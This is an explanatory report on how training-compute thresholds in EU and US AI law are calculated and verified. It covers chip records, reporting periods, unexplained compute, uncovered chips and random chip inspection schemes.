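# Training-Compute Thresholds and Split Training: Reporting Periods, Chips and Model Lineages

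## What a training-compute threshold counts and what chip records show

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations written into a statute or draft treaty. A developer that uses more operations than that to train an AI model takes on legal duties, such as notifying a regulator or publishing a safety framework. The European Union, California and New York have all adopted such thresholds since 2024.

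The operations run on chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerators, housed by the thousand in data centres. Anyone who wants to check whether a developer has passed a threshold will therefore want to look at the chips. But a chip's records show how busy that chip was and in which month, whereas the legal duty depends on a model. Much of the difficulty in enforcing thresholds comes from this mismatch.

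### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of decimal notation. It is easily confused with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares the compute that goes into a model to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s would then be the speedometer reading. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times as high as one of 10²⁵.

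For a language model there is a simple estimate. The model consists of parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The training text comes in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. For every token the computer makes a forward pass, in which it runs the text through the network to predict what comes next. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so with N parameters the forward pass costs about 2N operations. Then comes a backward pass, in which the computer works out how the error would change if each parameter changed. This takes about twice as much work, 4N. Together that makes 6N per token, and for D tokens:

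C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, applies the formula to Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the input text, but the error is small for such a rough rule. Erben and colleagues include that computation and get 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 7 per cent more.

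The rule needs adjusting for some designs. In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network processes any one token, so N should be the number of active parameters, not the total that the developer advertises. A smaller model can also take more compute than a larger one if it is trained on more tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include as examples a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, and one with only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

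The other way to estimate starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach. It is always well below one, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for the results of earlier calculations. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 per cent as the usual range for language models.

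Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. The cluster's peak was therefore about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At an assumed 40 per cent utilisation, it would have needed about 67 days to do 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the 67 days but not the utilisation could only place the total between 1.9 × 10²⁵ (at 20 per cent) and 5.7 × 10²⁵ (at 60 per cent). That range is narrow enough to place the model above one legal threshold and below another, but a similar estimate would be of little use for a model close to a threshold.

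Erben and colleagues find that the two estimates give similar results where developers have disclosed the inputs for both. They also cite earlier work in which the estimates differed by a factor of two at most, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. The Commission lets providers choose their method as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent, so a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used slightly more than 10²⁵. The Commission also wants every operation to count equally whatever the number format, although halving the precision typically doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second.

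Two correctly calculated figures for the same model's training compute can also differ because they cover different stages of training. Published figures often cover only the last large pre-training run, in which the model learns from a huge and varied body of text. They omit the later fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model further for particular tasks or behaviour. The EU AI Act refers to the *cumulative* amount of computation.

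### Why lawmakers use this number, and where they have set it

Lawmakers use training compute because it is a fair guide to what a model will be able to do. Researchers have found scaling laws, under which a model's errors in predicting unfamiliar text fall smoothly as developers increase its parameters, its data and with them its compute. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Its smaller versions could do almost no arithmetic, and then performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model, and an outsider can check the figure at least roughly without learning trade secrets. Large amounts of compute also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold does not affect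 universities and small firms. The paper recommends using a threshold to select models for closer scrutiny, not to measure danger. This seems right, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires.

The thresholds that matter most here are these:

| Instrument | Threshold | What follows for the developer | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission guidelines | 10²³ FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | The Commission will normally regard the model as "general-purpose"; duties on documentation, copyright and training data | Duties apply since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026; the guidelines are not binding |
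| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; duties to notify, evaluate, mitigate risks, report incidents and secure the model | Duties apply since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Transparency reports and incident reports; a public safety framework from large developers | In force since January 2026 |
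| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Similar to California, with faster incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the federal government | Lapsed: President Biden issued it in October 2023 and President Trump revoked it on taking office |

The lower of the two European values is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. The Commission gives the example of a model that only transcribes speech, which is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. The higher value creates a presumption that a provider may try to rebut. In April 2026, the European Commission's *General FAQ* listed both values, along with a longer deadline of August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began. Erben and colleagues would prefer to raise the higher value from 10²⁵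 to 10²⁶ because they think the current one covers too many models of earlier generations.

In the United States, lawmaking on frontier AI has shifted to the states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "frontier model", and New York's lawmakers have since copied that definition almost word for word, as the text from the New York State Senate shows. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that by late November the state had opened its registration portal and the Attorney General had announced an AI enforcement unit. Illinois has a comparable statute, SB 315, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE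 Act* gives its effective date as the start of 2027 too. In both California and New York, the heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold for systemic risk and well below the American thresholds. This is clear because Meta published the inputs to the calculation. When a developer publishes nothing, or a model's weights come partly from someone else's training run, determining whether the model crosses a threshold depends on records and on rules about what to count. The laws differ in how they treat modified or distilled models.

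Under these laws, a duty can begin before the operations have taken place. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model *will* pass 10²⁵ operations. California and New York define frontier developers to include anyone who has started training and intends to use enough compute. The total in a first report may therefore be a planned figure, which chip records can't confirm because they don't cover future operations.

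### What a chip record contains

The most common chip record is the operator's log of how many chips were running, for how long and at what utilisation. Developers keep these logs anyway, since compute is one of their largest expenses. The logs become unwieldy for very large clusters. Erben and colleagues estimate that hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, and they suggest that regulators accept averages over the whole run instead of a log for every device. Using averages is sensible, but someone must first decide which chips belonged to which run.

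Cloud companies have a second kind of record. For billing and maintenance, they track how many accelerators a customer had, how those were connected, and for how long. A regulator could calculate a compute budget for the customer from these records. A customer with tens of thousands of closely connected chips over several months was very probably training something large. But as Erben and colleagues point out, the budget is only an upper bound on the size of any one training run, and a developer may spread its work over several cloud companies. Many large developers are also closely tied to a cloud company or own their data centres, so their records are hardly independent evidence.

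Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that every chip log its own activity, with regular inspections and tracking of chips from the factory onwards. If governments implemented this system comprehensively, it could expose both false declarations and undeclared training runs. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the necessary technology was not yet available.

All of these records measure a chip's activity without showing its purpose. When two programs share a GPU, standard tools cannot measure each one's utilisation separately, so a GPU that trains one model while answering users' questions with another yields a single figure for both. When the two programs use different number formats, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the peak speed of the smallest format. This errs on the side of overstating the total, and it doesn't show which model the operations were for.

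### A model's total and a chip's record

A threshold applies to a total that belongs to a model. A chip record gives an amount that belongs to one chip and one period. To get from records to the total, a verifier (the regulator, inspector or foreign state that checks a developer's claims) has to calculate something like this:

T(m) = Σ s(m, c, t) × r(c, t)

Here r(c, t) is the number of operations that chip c did in period t, and s(m, c, t) is the share of them that the law counts towards model m. The sum runs over every chip and every period. A good chip record gives r but not s. If a record is missing, its term drops out of the sum, and the total gives no sign of the gap.

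Suppose a data centre reports 6 × 10²⁵ operations for each half of a year. Its records would be the same in each of the following three cases. If the developer spent the whole year training one model, that model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ and California's threshold applies. If it trained two unrelated models, one in each half, neither reaches the threshold. If it trained a single model but used a third of the operations to serve customers, the model's total is 8 × 10²⁵, which is also below the threshold.

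A cluster's chip records will differ from the legal total even if the cluster works on only one model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider need not count operations for evaluating the model or for exploratory research that only taught its engineers something. It also does not count recomputation, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and calculating them again when the backward pass needs them. The chip performs those operations twice, but they count only once toward the legal total.

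If the number of chips changes during training, the Commission instructs developers to apply the hardware formula to each period in which the number was constant, then add up the results. This is easy for a developer who knows which periods and chips belonged to the run, but a verifier who has only the records must first determine which ones did.

A verifier could instead use 6ND, which attributes operations to a particular model and to each stage of its training. However, this method requires the model's architecture and the size of its training data, which developers treat as more sensitive than utilisation figures and which a log of chip activity does not reveal. Erben and colleagues favour the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and protects secrets, but they concede that it cannot show where the operations went. So the estimate that is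 easiest to check from outside is the weakest for establishing which model it describes. They also want developers to submit both estimates, and would treat a discrepancy of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. This would catch gross errors but, as they admit, would not reliably catch a developer who prepared two consistent false figures. Because honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, the comparison is also of little use near a threshold.

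The revoked US order made the same distinction. Besides setting a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models, it required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is a measure of the hardware's speed. A cluster with exactly that peak, running at 40 per cent utilisation, would need 29 days to do 10²⁶ operations. A regulator who knows of the cluster therefore knows that its owner could train a model above the threshold in a month, but not whether the owner did so.

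Some proposals for verification rely on launch-time attestation, which is signed evidence of what hardware and software started. The chip holds a secret key that its manufacturer has certified. When the machine starts, it computes a short fingerprint of the firmware and programs it loads, and the chip signs this fingerprint together with a fresh random number from the verifier, so that nobody can reuse an old signature. The verifier can then be fairly confident that a genuine chip of a certain type started an approved program. The signature does not show how long the program ran afterwards or which weights it trained. An approved program could count its own training steps and take fingerprints of the weights it loads, but somebody would have to design, collect and check these additional records.

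Adding up chip records gives a model's total training compute only if every contribution is recorded and the verifier can link each one to the right model. This can fail in three ways. A training run may extend over several reporting periods, with no single report large enough to show that the model has passed the threshold. Some chips may keep no records, so the sum omits their work. The model may also have taken weights or training data from earlier models, known as its lineage, whose operations appear in other parties' records or in none.

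## Training spread over several reporting periods

A developer files a report every quarter, or an inspector visits every few months, and each report or visit covers only the time since the last one. When training takes longer than one period, whether anyone notices that the model has passed a threshold depends on how regulators and inspectors add up the compute used in each period.

### Three ways to count over time

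Suppose a verifier already knows how many operations went into one particular model in each quarter. The simplest method is to compare each quarter's amount with the threshold and start again from zero in the next. Another is a rolling window, in which the verifier adds up, say, the last four quarters and compares that sum. A running total, by contrast, belongs to the weights. Each time the developer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that point in training, the checkpoint's total A is:

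A(new checkpoint) = A(checkpoint that training started from) + operations since then

The total goes back to zero only when training begins from fresh random weights. Here are three ways of putting 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations into a model, which is enough to pass the American threshold of 10²⁶:

| Operations by quarter | Largest single quarter | Largest four-quarter sum | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
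| Three quarters of 4 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Six quarters of 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 6 × 10²⁵, a year's pause, then 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

Separate quarterly totals miss all three models, and the rolling window catches only the first. A longer window would catch more, but a slow enough run or a long enough pause can outlast any fixed window. Only the running total measures the quantity the threshold refers to.

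The running total is also the hardest of the three to check. A verifier with only chip records can calculate quarterly and four-quarter sums for a whole data centre and treat them as upper limits for any one model. For a running total, the verifier must also know which checkpoint each quarter's training started from. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) describes how a developer could cheat by reporting one long run as many short ones, each "initialized" with the previous run's final weights. He proposes making developers prove that every run began from fresh random weights.

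### What ends a run

That remedy depends on an agreed definition of a training run. Developers often stop training, return to an earlier point and start again, so a rule has to state which of these events resets the compute count to zero.

Pausing a training run does not change the model's weights. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, points out that a developer can stop a run, save the weights and the state of the optimiser (the procedure that decides how far to adjust each weight), and resume on different hardware. Many stops are involuntary. The report mentions Meta's logbook for its OPT language models, in which the engineers recorded that failures kept them from training for more than a day or two at a stretch on a cluster of 128 machines. If every stop counted as the end of a run, hardly any large run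 would reach a threshold.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint is a harder case. Suppose a developer trains for 3 × 10²⁵ operations and saves a checkpoint, trains for another 2 × 10²⁵, finds a bug, returns to the checkpoint and trains for 6 × 10²⁵ more. The running total for the finished weights is 9 × 10²⁵, because the abandoned branch contributed nothing to them, but the chips performed 1.1 × 10²⁶. The figures fall on opposite sides of the American threshold, so the law needs to specify which one counts. The lower one seems to fit the purpose of a threshold better, since the discarded operations did not make the model more capable. The verifier would still need an explanation for the abandoned branch, because in the chip records it looks just like a second, undeclared model.

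Developers also train finished models on newer text, sometimes a year after release, and often release the result under a new name. This is called continued pre-training, and computationally it is the same as resuming a run after a long pause. If the original training took 8 × 10²⁵ operations and the update took 3 × 10²⁵, the total for the updated model is 1.1 × 10²⁶. A rule that treats a release or a new name as the end of a run would exempt this model but cover one trained in the same way without a release partway through. The EU's reference to "cumulative" computation fits better with adding the two amounts.

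### The quarterly rule that the United States proposed

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, proposed a rule to carry out Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2024). This was the closest any government came to a system of quarterly reports. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds at the time.

A company would have had to notify BIS by email in January, April, July and October if it was engaged in an "applicable activity" or planned one within six months. The two applicable activities were conducting "any AI model training run using more than" 10²⁶ operations and acquiring or developing a very large computing cluster. An April notification, for example, would have had to include any such activity planned up to mid-October. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days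 to answer. The questions had to cover ongoing and planned training, the security of the training process, who owned and held the weights, and the results of safety tests. A company with nothing further to report would still have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row.

Reports were quarterly, but the threshold applied to the whole training run. A run that used 4 × 10²⁵ operations in each of three quarters would have counted as one run of 1.2 × 10²⁶. Because the duty also covered planned training, the company would normally have had to notify BIS before the run was complete. This approach avoids the crudest mistake, which is to test each quarter's compute against the threshold separately, and it shows that frequent reporting does not by itself create a loophole.

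The Federal Register text defined "training or training run" as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, expressly including fine-tuning, but it had no provision on when a run ends or on adding several runs together. A company might have used 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and, some months later, 4 × 10²⁵ for further training of the same weights. This could be read as a single process above the threshold or as two runs, neither of which the company had to report. BIS could ask about earlier training in its follow-up questions, which "may not be limited to" the listed topics, but only companies that had already notified it would have received those questions.

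The dispute never arose. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Two months later, President Trump revoked the order that BIS was carrying out.

### How unexplained compute builds up

BIS would have relied on companies to describe their own runs. A verifier who doesn't trust the developer can instead account for everything the chips did and check that the leftover computing capacity is too small for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which secure hardware issues a signed receipt for each workload, and the operator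 shows that the receipts add up to the capacity of its data centres. The paper gives the example of an operator proving that a set of chips did no AI work in a particular month.

Proof about one month leaves the other months open, and in practice the receipts will never add up exactly. Consider a developer with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running at 40 per cent utilisation. In a 90-day quarter, or about 7.8 million seconds, they do

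100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

Suppose that the inspectors are satisfied if they can match 95 per cent of this to verified workloads. (The 5 per cent is an illustration, not a figure from any treaty.) The remainder is then about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations per quarter, roughly a sixth of the American threshold, which looks harmless by itself. The remainders add up to 9.3 × 10²⁵ after six quarters and 1.09 × 10²⁶ after seven, enough for a model above the threshold, although the developer has passed every inspection.

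The unexplained share is equivalent to 5,000 chips working full time for 21 months. This is well within the range of activity that verification is supposed to catch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), one of the fullest accounts of the subject, defines large-scale use as thousands of chips over multiple months.

The general condition for the accounts to rule out a violation is

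u × P × L < H

where u is the share of the work that may remain unexplained, P is the number of operations per second that the whole fleet actually achieves, L is the length of the longest run worth worrying about, and H is the threshold. The length of the reporting period does not appear. With monthly reports the inspectors would see 21 small remainders instead of seven larger ones, and the sum would be the same. They can tighten u, or they can keep adding up the remainders over the whole of L.

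Tightening u is difficult because honest developers also leave some of their chips' work unexplained. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips have done 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra operations are recomputation, which repeats work to save memory. A third of the chips' work would then be unexplained unless the verifier could also check how much recomputation the run needed. Baker and colleagues also treat duplicated operations as a problem for compute accounting. It also matters whether the inspectors count operations or chip-hours. If they leave 5 per cent of chip-hours unexplained and the chips reach 60 per cent utilisation during those hours, a training run spread across them would pass 10²⁶ operations in the fifth quarter.

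Alternatively, the verifier could carry the balance forward, adding each quarter's unexplained operations to an account for each fleet and comparing the balance with the threshold. There must be ways to reduce the balance, because if it can only rise, an honest developer with a steady 5 per cent remainder will fail in its seventh quarter too.

A developer could clear an old gap by later producing the training transcript for it, meaning the data order, settings and checkpoints from which someone can partly repeat the run. This requires storing transcripts for years, and Shavit notes that a single checkpoint may take up terabytes. The verifier could also let errors cancel across periods. If its estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the errors will largely offset each other over seven quarters, while a steady diversion of chips will add up. This only works if the account can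 record a negative remainder, and it doesn't correct errors that always run in the same direction, such as unreported recomputation.

The account would also need to carry over when chips change owners or customers change suppliers. If a company sells its chips and the buyer's balance starts at zero, the old remainder is no longer tracked, even though any weights trained with it still exist. A similar problem arises when customers use several cloud companies, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) concludes that the companies would probably have to share their figures for each customer. Otherwise, a customer could move from one company to the next, and each would have a record of only a few months.

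Random chip inspection is better than this kind of bookkeeping at detecting long training runs. Shavit calculates that training on fewer chips for longer reduces the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent, because inspectors have more opportunities to pick each chip.

Finally, the verifier could let old balances expire, for example by striking out any remainder more than two years old on the grounds that nobody would still be using it. This is another rolling window, and it is safe only if no run worth worrying about lasts longer than the window.

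### Whether slow training is worth doing

Commercial competition probably discourages developers from training for very long. The developer with 5,000 unexplained chips needs 21 months to do 1.09 × 10²⁶ operations. A competitor with 100,000 of the same chips needs about a month, so it can start 20 months later, with better methods, and still finish at the same time.

Sevilla and colleagues turned this into a formula. They imagine a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline, which must decide when to buy its chips and start. Suppose that the computing power a dollar buys grows at a rate g per year, and that T years remain. Waiting a short time d makes the run faster by a fraction g × d, because the chips are better, but it also uses up a fraction d/T of the remaining time. Waiting therefore pays as long as g is greater than 1/T, and the best moment to start is when the two are equal:

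T = 1/g

Better algorithms and growing budgets are also reasons to wait, so their growth rates add to that of the hardware:

T = 1/(gH + gS + gI)

With hardware growth alone (gH, 0.28 a year on their 2022 estimate), the best length for a training run was about 3.6 years. Adding growth in software (gS, 0.54) and investment (gI, 1.03) reduced it to six and a half months. A developer that rents a small part of a cloud company's capacity has an even stronger incentive to wait and then train briefly on many more chips.

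Epoch AI has since updated the figures. It estimates that algorithms improve threefold each year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. As continuous growth rates these are 1.10 and 0.30, which add up to 1.40, so the longest worthwhile training run is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch leaves out growth in investment because it now thinks that developers can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run, and so need not delay the start until they have more money. Including the old investment figure would give about five months.

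It is not yet clear whether developers obey this limit. Epoch AI finds from data on 38 models that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, it would not reach the limit until May 2027.

The formula also depends on what a developer can change during a run. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* objected that developers routinely save checkpoints and can resume from them with improved learning methods, so some runs will survive several upgrades. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues extended their analysis to a developer that keeps adding new hardware but fixes its software at the start, which gives a best length of 10.2 months at their original growth rates. If software improvements benefit a run already in progress, there is less reason to wait for them. Applying the same method to that case gives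 a best length of ln(1 + gS/gH)/gS, or about 17 months at Epoch's current rates.

These lengths can now take the place of L in the condition for unexplained compute. For a threshold of 10²⁶ and the same type of chip as before, the largest share that may remain unexplained is:

| Longest run considered | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6 months (Epoch AI's current estimate) | 11% | 1.1% |
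| 17 months (software upgraded during the run) | 5.6% | 0.56% |
| 40 months (hardware progress only) | 2.4% | 0.24% |

The commercial argument works for the smaller fleet. Passing 10²⁶ with 5 per cent of 100,000 chips takes about 19 months, and nobody following Epoch's formula would train for that long. With 5 per cent of a million chips, however, a developer can pass 10²⁶ within a single quarter, so the formula does not rule out such a run. The same is true of the smaller fleet if the threshold is the EU's 10²⁵.

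The argument is weaker still under a treaty that restrains AI development. The best length of a run, T, is the inverse of the rate of progress, so halving that rate doubles T. An agreement that stopped all improvement in algorithms but left hardware to develop as before would raise T to 1/0.30 years, or 40 months (the last row of the table). Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* similarly says, without mentioning treaties, that runs could last more than a year if developers expect slower progress in algorithms and hardware, or slower growth in investment.

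A treaty would also change the comparison behind the formula. Without one, a slow run is a poor investment because somebody else will start later and overtake it. If a treaty forbids everyone from training above the threshold, and the others comply, nobody will overtake the slow run, and a model that took three years to train may still be the most capable in the world. A developer that trains in secret also can't save its compute until better chips arrive. It has a small share of chip time each quarter and loses whatever it doesn't use, so it has a strong reason to start at once. A two-year expiry date for unexplained compute might therefore be longer than necessary in today's market but much too short under such a treaty.

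## Training spread over chips that keep no records

The calculations so far assume that the inspected fleet includes every chip a developer could train on. But a verifier can only add up the work of covered chips, those that are registered and keep the required records. If a developer trains on other chips, the accounts for its covered chips still balance because they don't include the other chips' capacity.

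### Coverage

Coverage is the share of usable compute that sits on covered chips:

κ = usable compute on covered chips / all usable compute

"Usable" means that each chip is weighted by how much it could contribute to a large training run. A gaming card that could contribute a quarter as much as a data-centre chip would count as a quarter of one.

The condition for ruling out a violation was u × P × L < H, where u is the unexplained share of the work, P the operations per second of the whole fleet, L the longest run worth worrying about and H the threshold. With incomplete coverage it becomes

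(1 − κ + κ × u) × P × L < H

where P now includes the uncovered chips. If coverage is 95 per cent and 5 per cent of the covered chips' work is unexplained, the bracket comes to 9.75 per cent, nearly twice what it would be with full coverage. For 100,000 chips and a threshold of 10²⁶, that only just passes if the longest plausible run is 8.6 months (where the limit was 11 per cent). It fails if runs can last 17 months (5.6 per cent).

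Even if perfect records on the covered chips brought u down to zero, (1 − κ) × P × L would remain. This is a floor on the size of run that a verifier can rule out, and Shavit acknowledges that his own proposal has such a floor. The formula gives the worst case, in which all the uncovered chips work on the same model. A more realistic floor is the most uncovered compute that any single party could gather, which is smaller but much harder to estimate.

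To calculate coverage, a verifier needs the total number of chips, which has to come from production figures because chip records omit the missing chips. This is feasible for new chips because few factories can make them. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen in 2023 that were capable of the required miniaturisation. Subtracting the destroyed and registered chips from the number that left the factories gives the number unaccounted for.

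### What falls outside

Chips sold before a rule takes effect will probably be the largest group without records at first. Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of suitable chips, many without the security features his proposal needs, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. A year later Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the number in the millions and knew of no central register. They suggest enclosing old chips in a tamper-proof box with a small secure processor, but the chips would have to be found first. New firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, could make some existing chips trackable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, gives this only a supplementary role, on the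 grounds that owners could decline the update.

Shavit expects old chips to matter less as newer ones outpace them. Their share of the total does shrink, but a legal threshold is a fixed number of operations. Suppose a country has 100,000 usable chips when its rule takes effect, covers every chip sold afterwards, and doubles its total stock each year. After three years the rule covers 87.5 per cent of the chips, but the original 100,000, unless they have broken down, can still do 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in a quarter, three times the American threshold. This uncovered capacity falls only when old chips wear out or their owners register them.

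Shavit deliberately leaves consumer graphics cards out of monitoring. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring chips, while the RTX 4090, a gaming card, can exchange 64. Large training runs depend on constant exchanges between chips, so gaming cards are currently a slow and expensive substitute. Shavit also objects to including them on moral grounds, because enforcement would mean watching what private citizens do on their own computers. Scher and Thiergart borrow their definition of an AI chip from US export controls, which are based on performance, performance per area and whether the maker markets the chip for data centres. They warn that the definition may have to change if pooled gaming cards become practical, although they expect informants or intelligence services to notice a large pool.

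Small clusters are often exempt, to spare universities and small firms the cost of compliance. Shavit would also have to exempt some large clusters, because the same chips run climate models and other scientific programs, and he knew of no simple way for a chip to detect that it is training a neural network. Until someone finds one, his guarantee covers only the chips that owners agree to have monitored, and the verifier has to push for a larger share over time.

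A regulator has no authority over chips in other countries, and may have little over its own country's military. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military sites. They would also like AI chips concentrated in few countries and buildings, so that an agreement needs to include fewer governments.

### Inspecting a random sample of chips

For chips inside the system, Shavit worked out how much inspection would be enough. His scheme has four parts.

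Each chip's firmware pauses the chip at random moments and takes a snapshot of the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before a snapshot. The firmware then computes a hash of the snapshot, a short fingerprint that no other data will match in practice, and stores it on the chip or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The owner keeps the snapshot.

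The owner must also keep a training transcript that explains how each set of weights came about.

The verifier periodically selects chips at random and inspects them physically, on site or at a neutral location. The inspector confirms each chip's serial number, reads its stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Physical inspection is necessary because a state with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its electronic safeguards, but would struggle to do so without leaving damage.

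Governments maintain a directory of who owns each chip, from which the verifier draws the sample.

If inspectors find one snapshot from a forbidden run and can match it to a transcript, they have caught the developer. So they need to inspect only enough chips to make one such find likely. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

s = (M / T) × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

where

q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × M))

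The symbols are:

- s: chips inspected per monitoring period
- p: the probability of detection that the verifier wants
- q: the chance that one randomly drawn chip holds incriminating evidence
- H: the size of the run, in FLOP
- a: the FLOP that one chip can do in a day
- T: the length of the run, in days
- C: the number of chips in the stock
- f: the average number of snapshots per chip per day
- M: the length of a monitoring period, in days

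The run needs H/(a × T) chips, and dividing by C gives its share of the stock. The term 1 − e^(−f × M) is the chance that a chip in use for a whole monitoring period has taken at least one snapshot. With one snapshot every ten days on average and a 30-day period, this chance is 95 per cent. Each inspection misses the run with probability 1 − q. There are s inspections in each of T/M periods, and the formula makes s large enough that the probability of them all missing the run is at most 1 − p.

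A snapshot from the first H operations of a run is not evidence of a violation, because the developer could lawfully have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H operations, in which any snapshot from the second H operations is incriminating. To catch runs of 10²⁶ operations, the verifier should set H at 5 × 10²⁵.

With that value and a stock of 10 million H100s, each running at its peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a developer that does the second half of its run in 30 days needs about 19,300 chips, or 0.19 per cent of the stock. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, inspectors must check about 1,255 chips every 30 days, or some 15,300 a year. Shavit thinks one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so about 15 people could do the work.

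His own figures for the same stock and the same 90 per cent chance show how quickly the work grows as the runs get smaller:

| Run to be detected | H (FLOP) | Days of work for one H100 | Chip inspections per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 3,640 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM, a Google language model from 2022 | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 29,600 | 299,000 |
| Projected model with 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 115,000 | 77,200 |
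| Projected model with 1 trillion parameters | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 1,470,000 | 6,020 |

Detecting a run ten times as large takes about a tenth as many inspections. Checking for runs the size of GPT-3 would mean inspecting the equivalent of a quarter of the world's chips every year (on the assumed stock of chips), which no inspectorate could manage. Checking for runs at the American threshold would be a modest job. Faster chips make detection harder because the same run occupies fewer of them. The assumption that chips run at peak speed is cautious, because at 40 per cent utilisation a run occupies two and a half times as many chip-days and is easier to find.

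### Splitting a run among covered chips

A developer who trains on fewer chips for longer gains little, because each chip then faces more rounds of inspection. To calculate how little, Shavit assumes that every chip in the run holds a snapshot. If the run would normally use a share b of the stock, and the developer stretches it to k times its length on 1/k as many chips, the probability of detection is

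1 − (1 − b/k)^(k × s)

Suppose the run normally uses 5 per cent of the chips and finishes within one monitoring period. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, the inspectors need ln(0.1)/ln(0.95), or about 44.9 inspections. If the developer stretches the run over ten periods, it uses only 0.5 per cent of the chips at a time, but the inspectors make about 449 inspections in all. The probability of detection is then 1 − 0.995⁴⁴⁹, or about 89.5 per cent, only half a percentage point lower.

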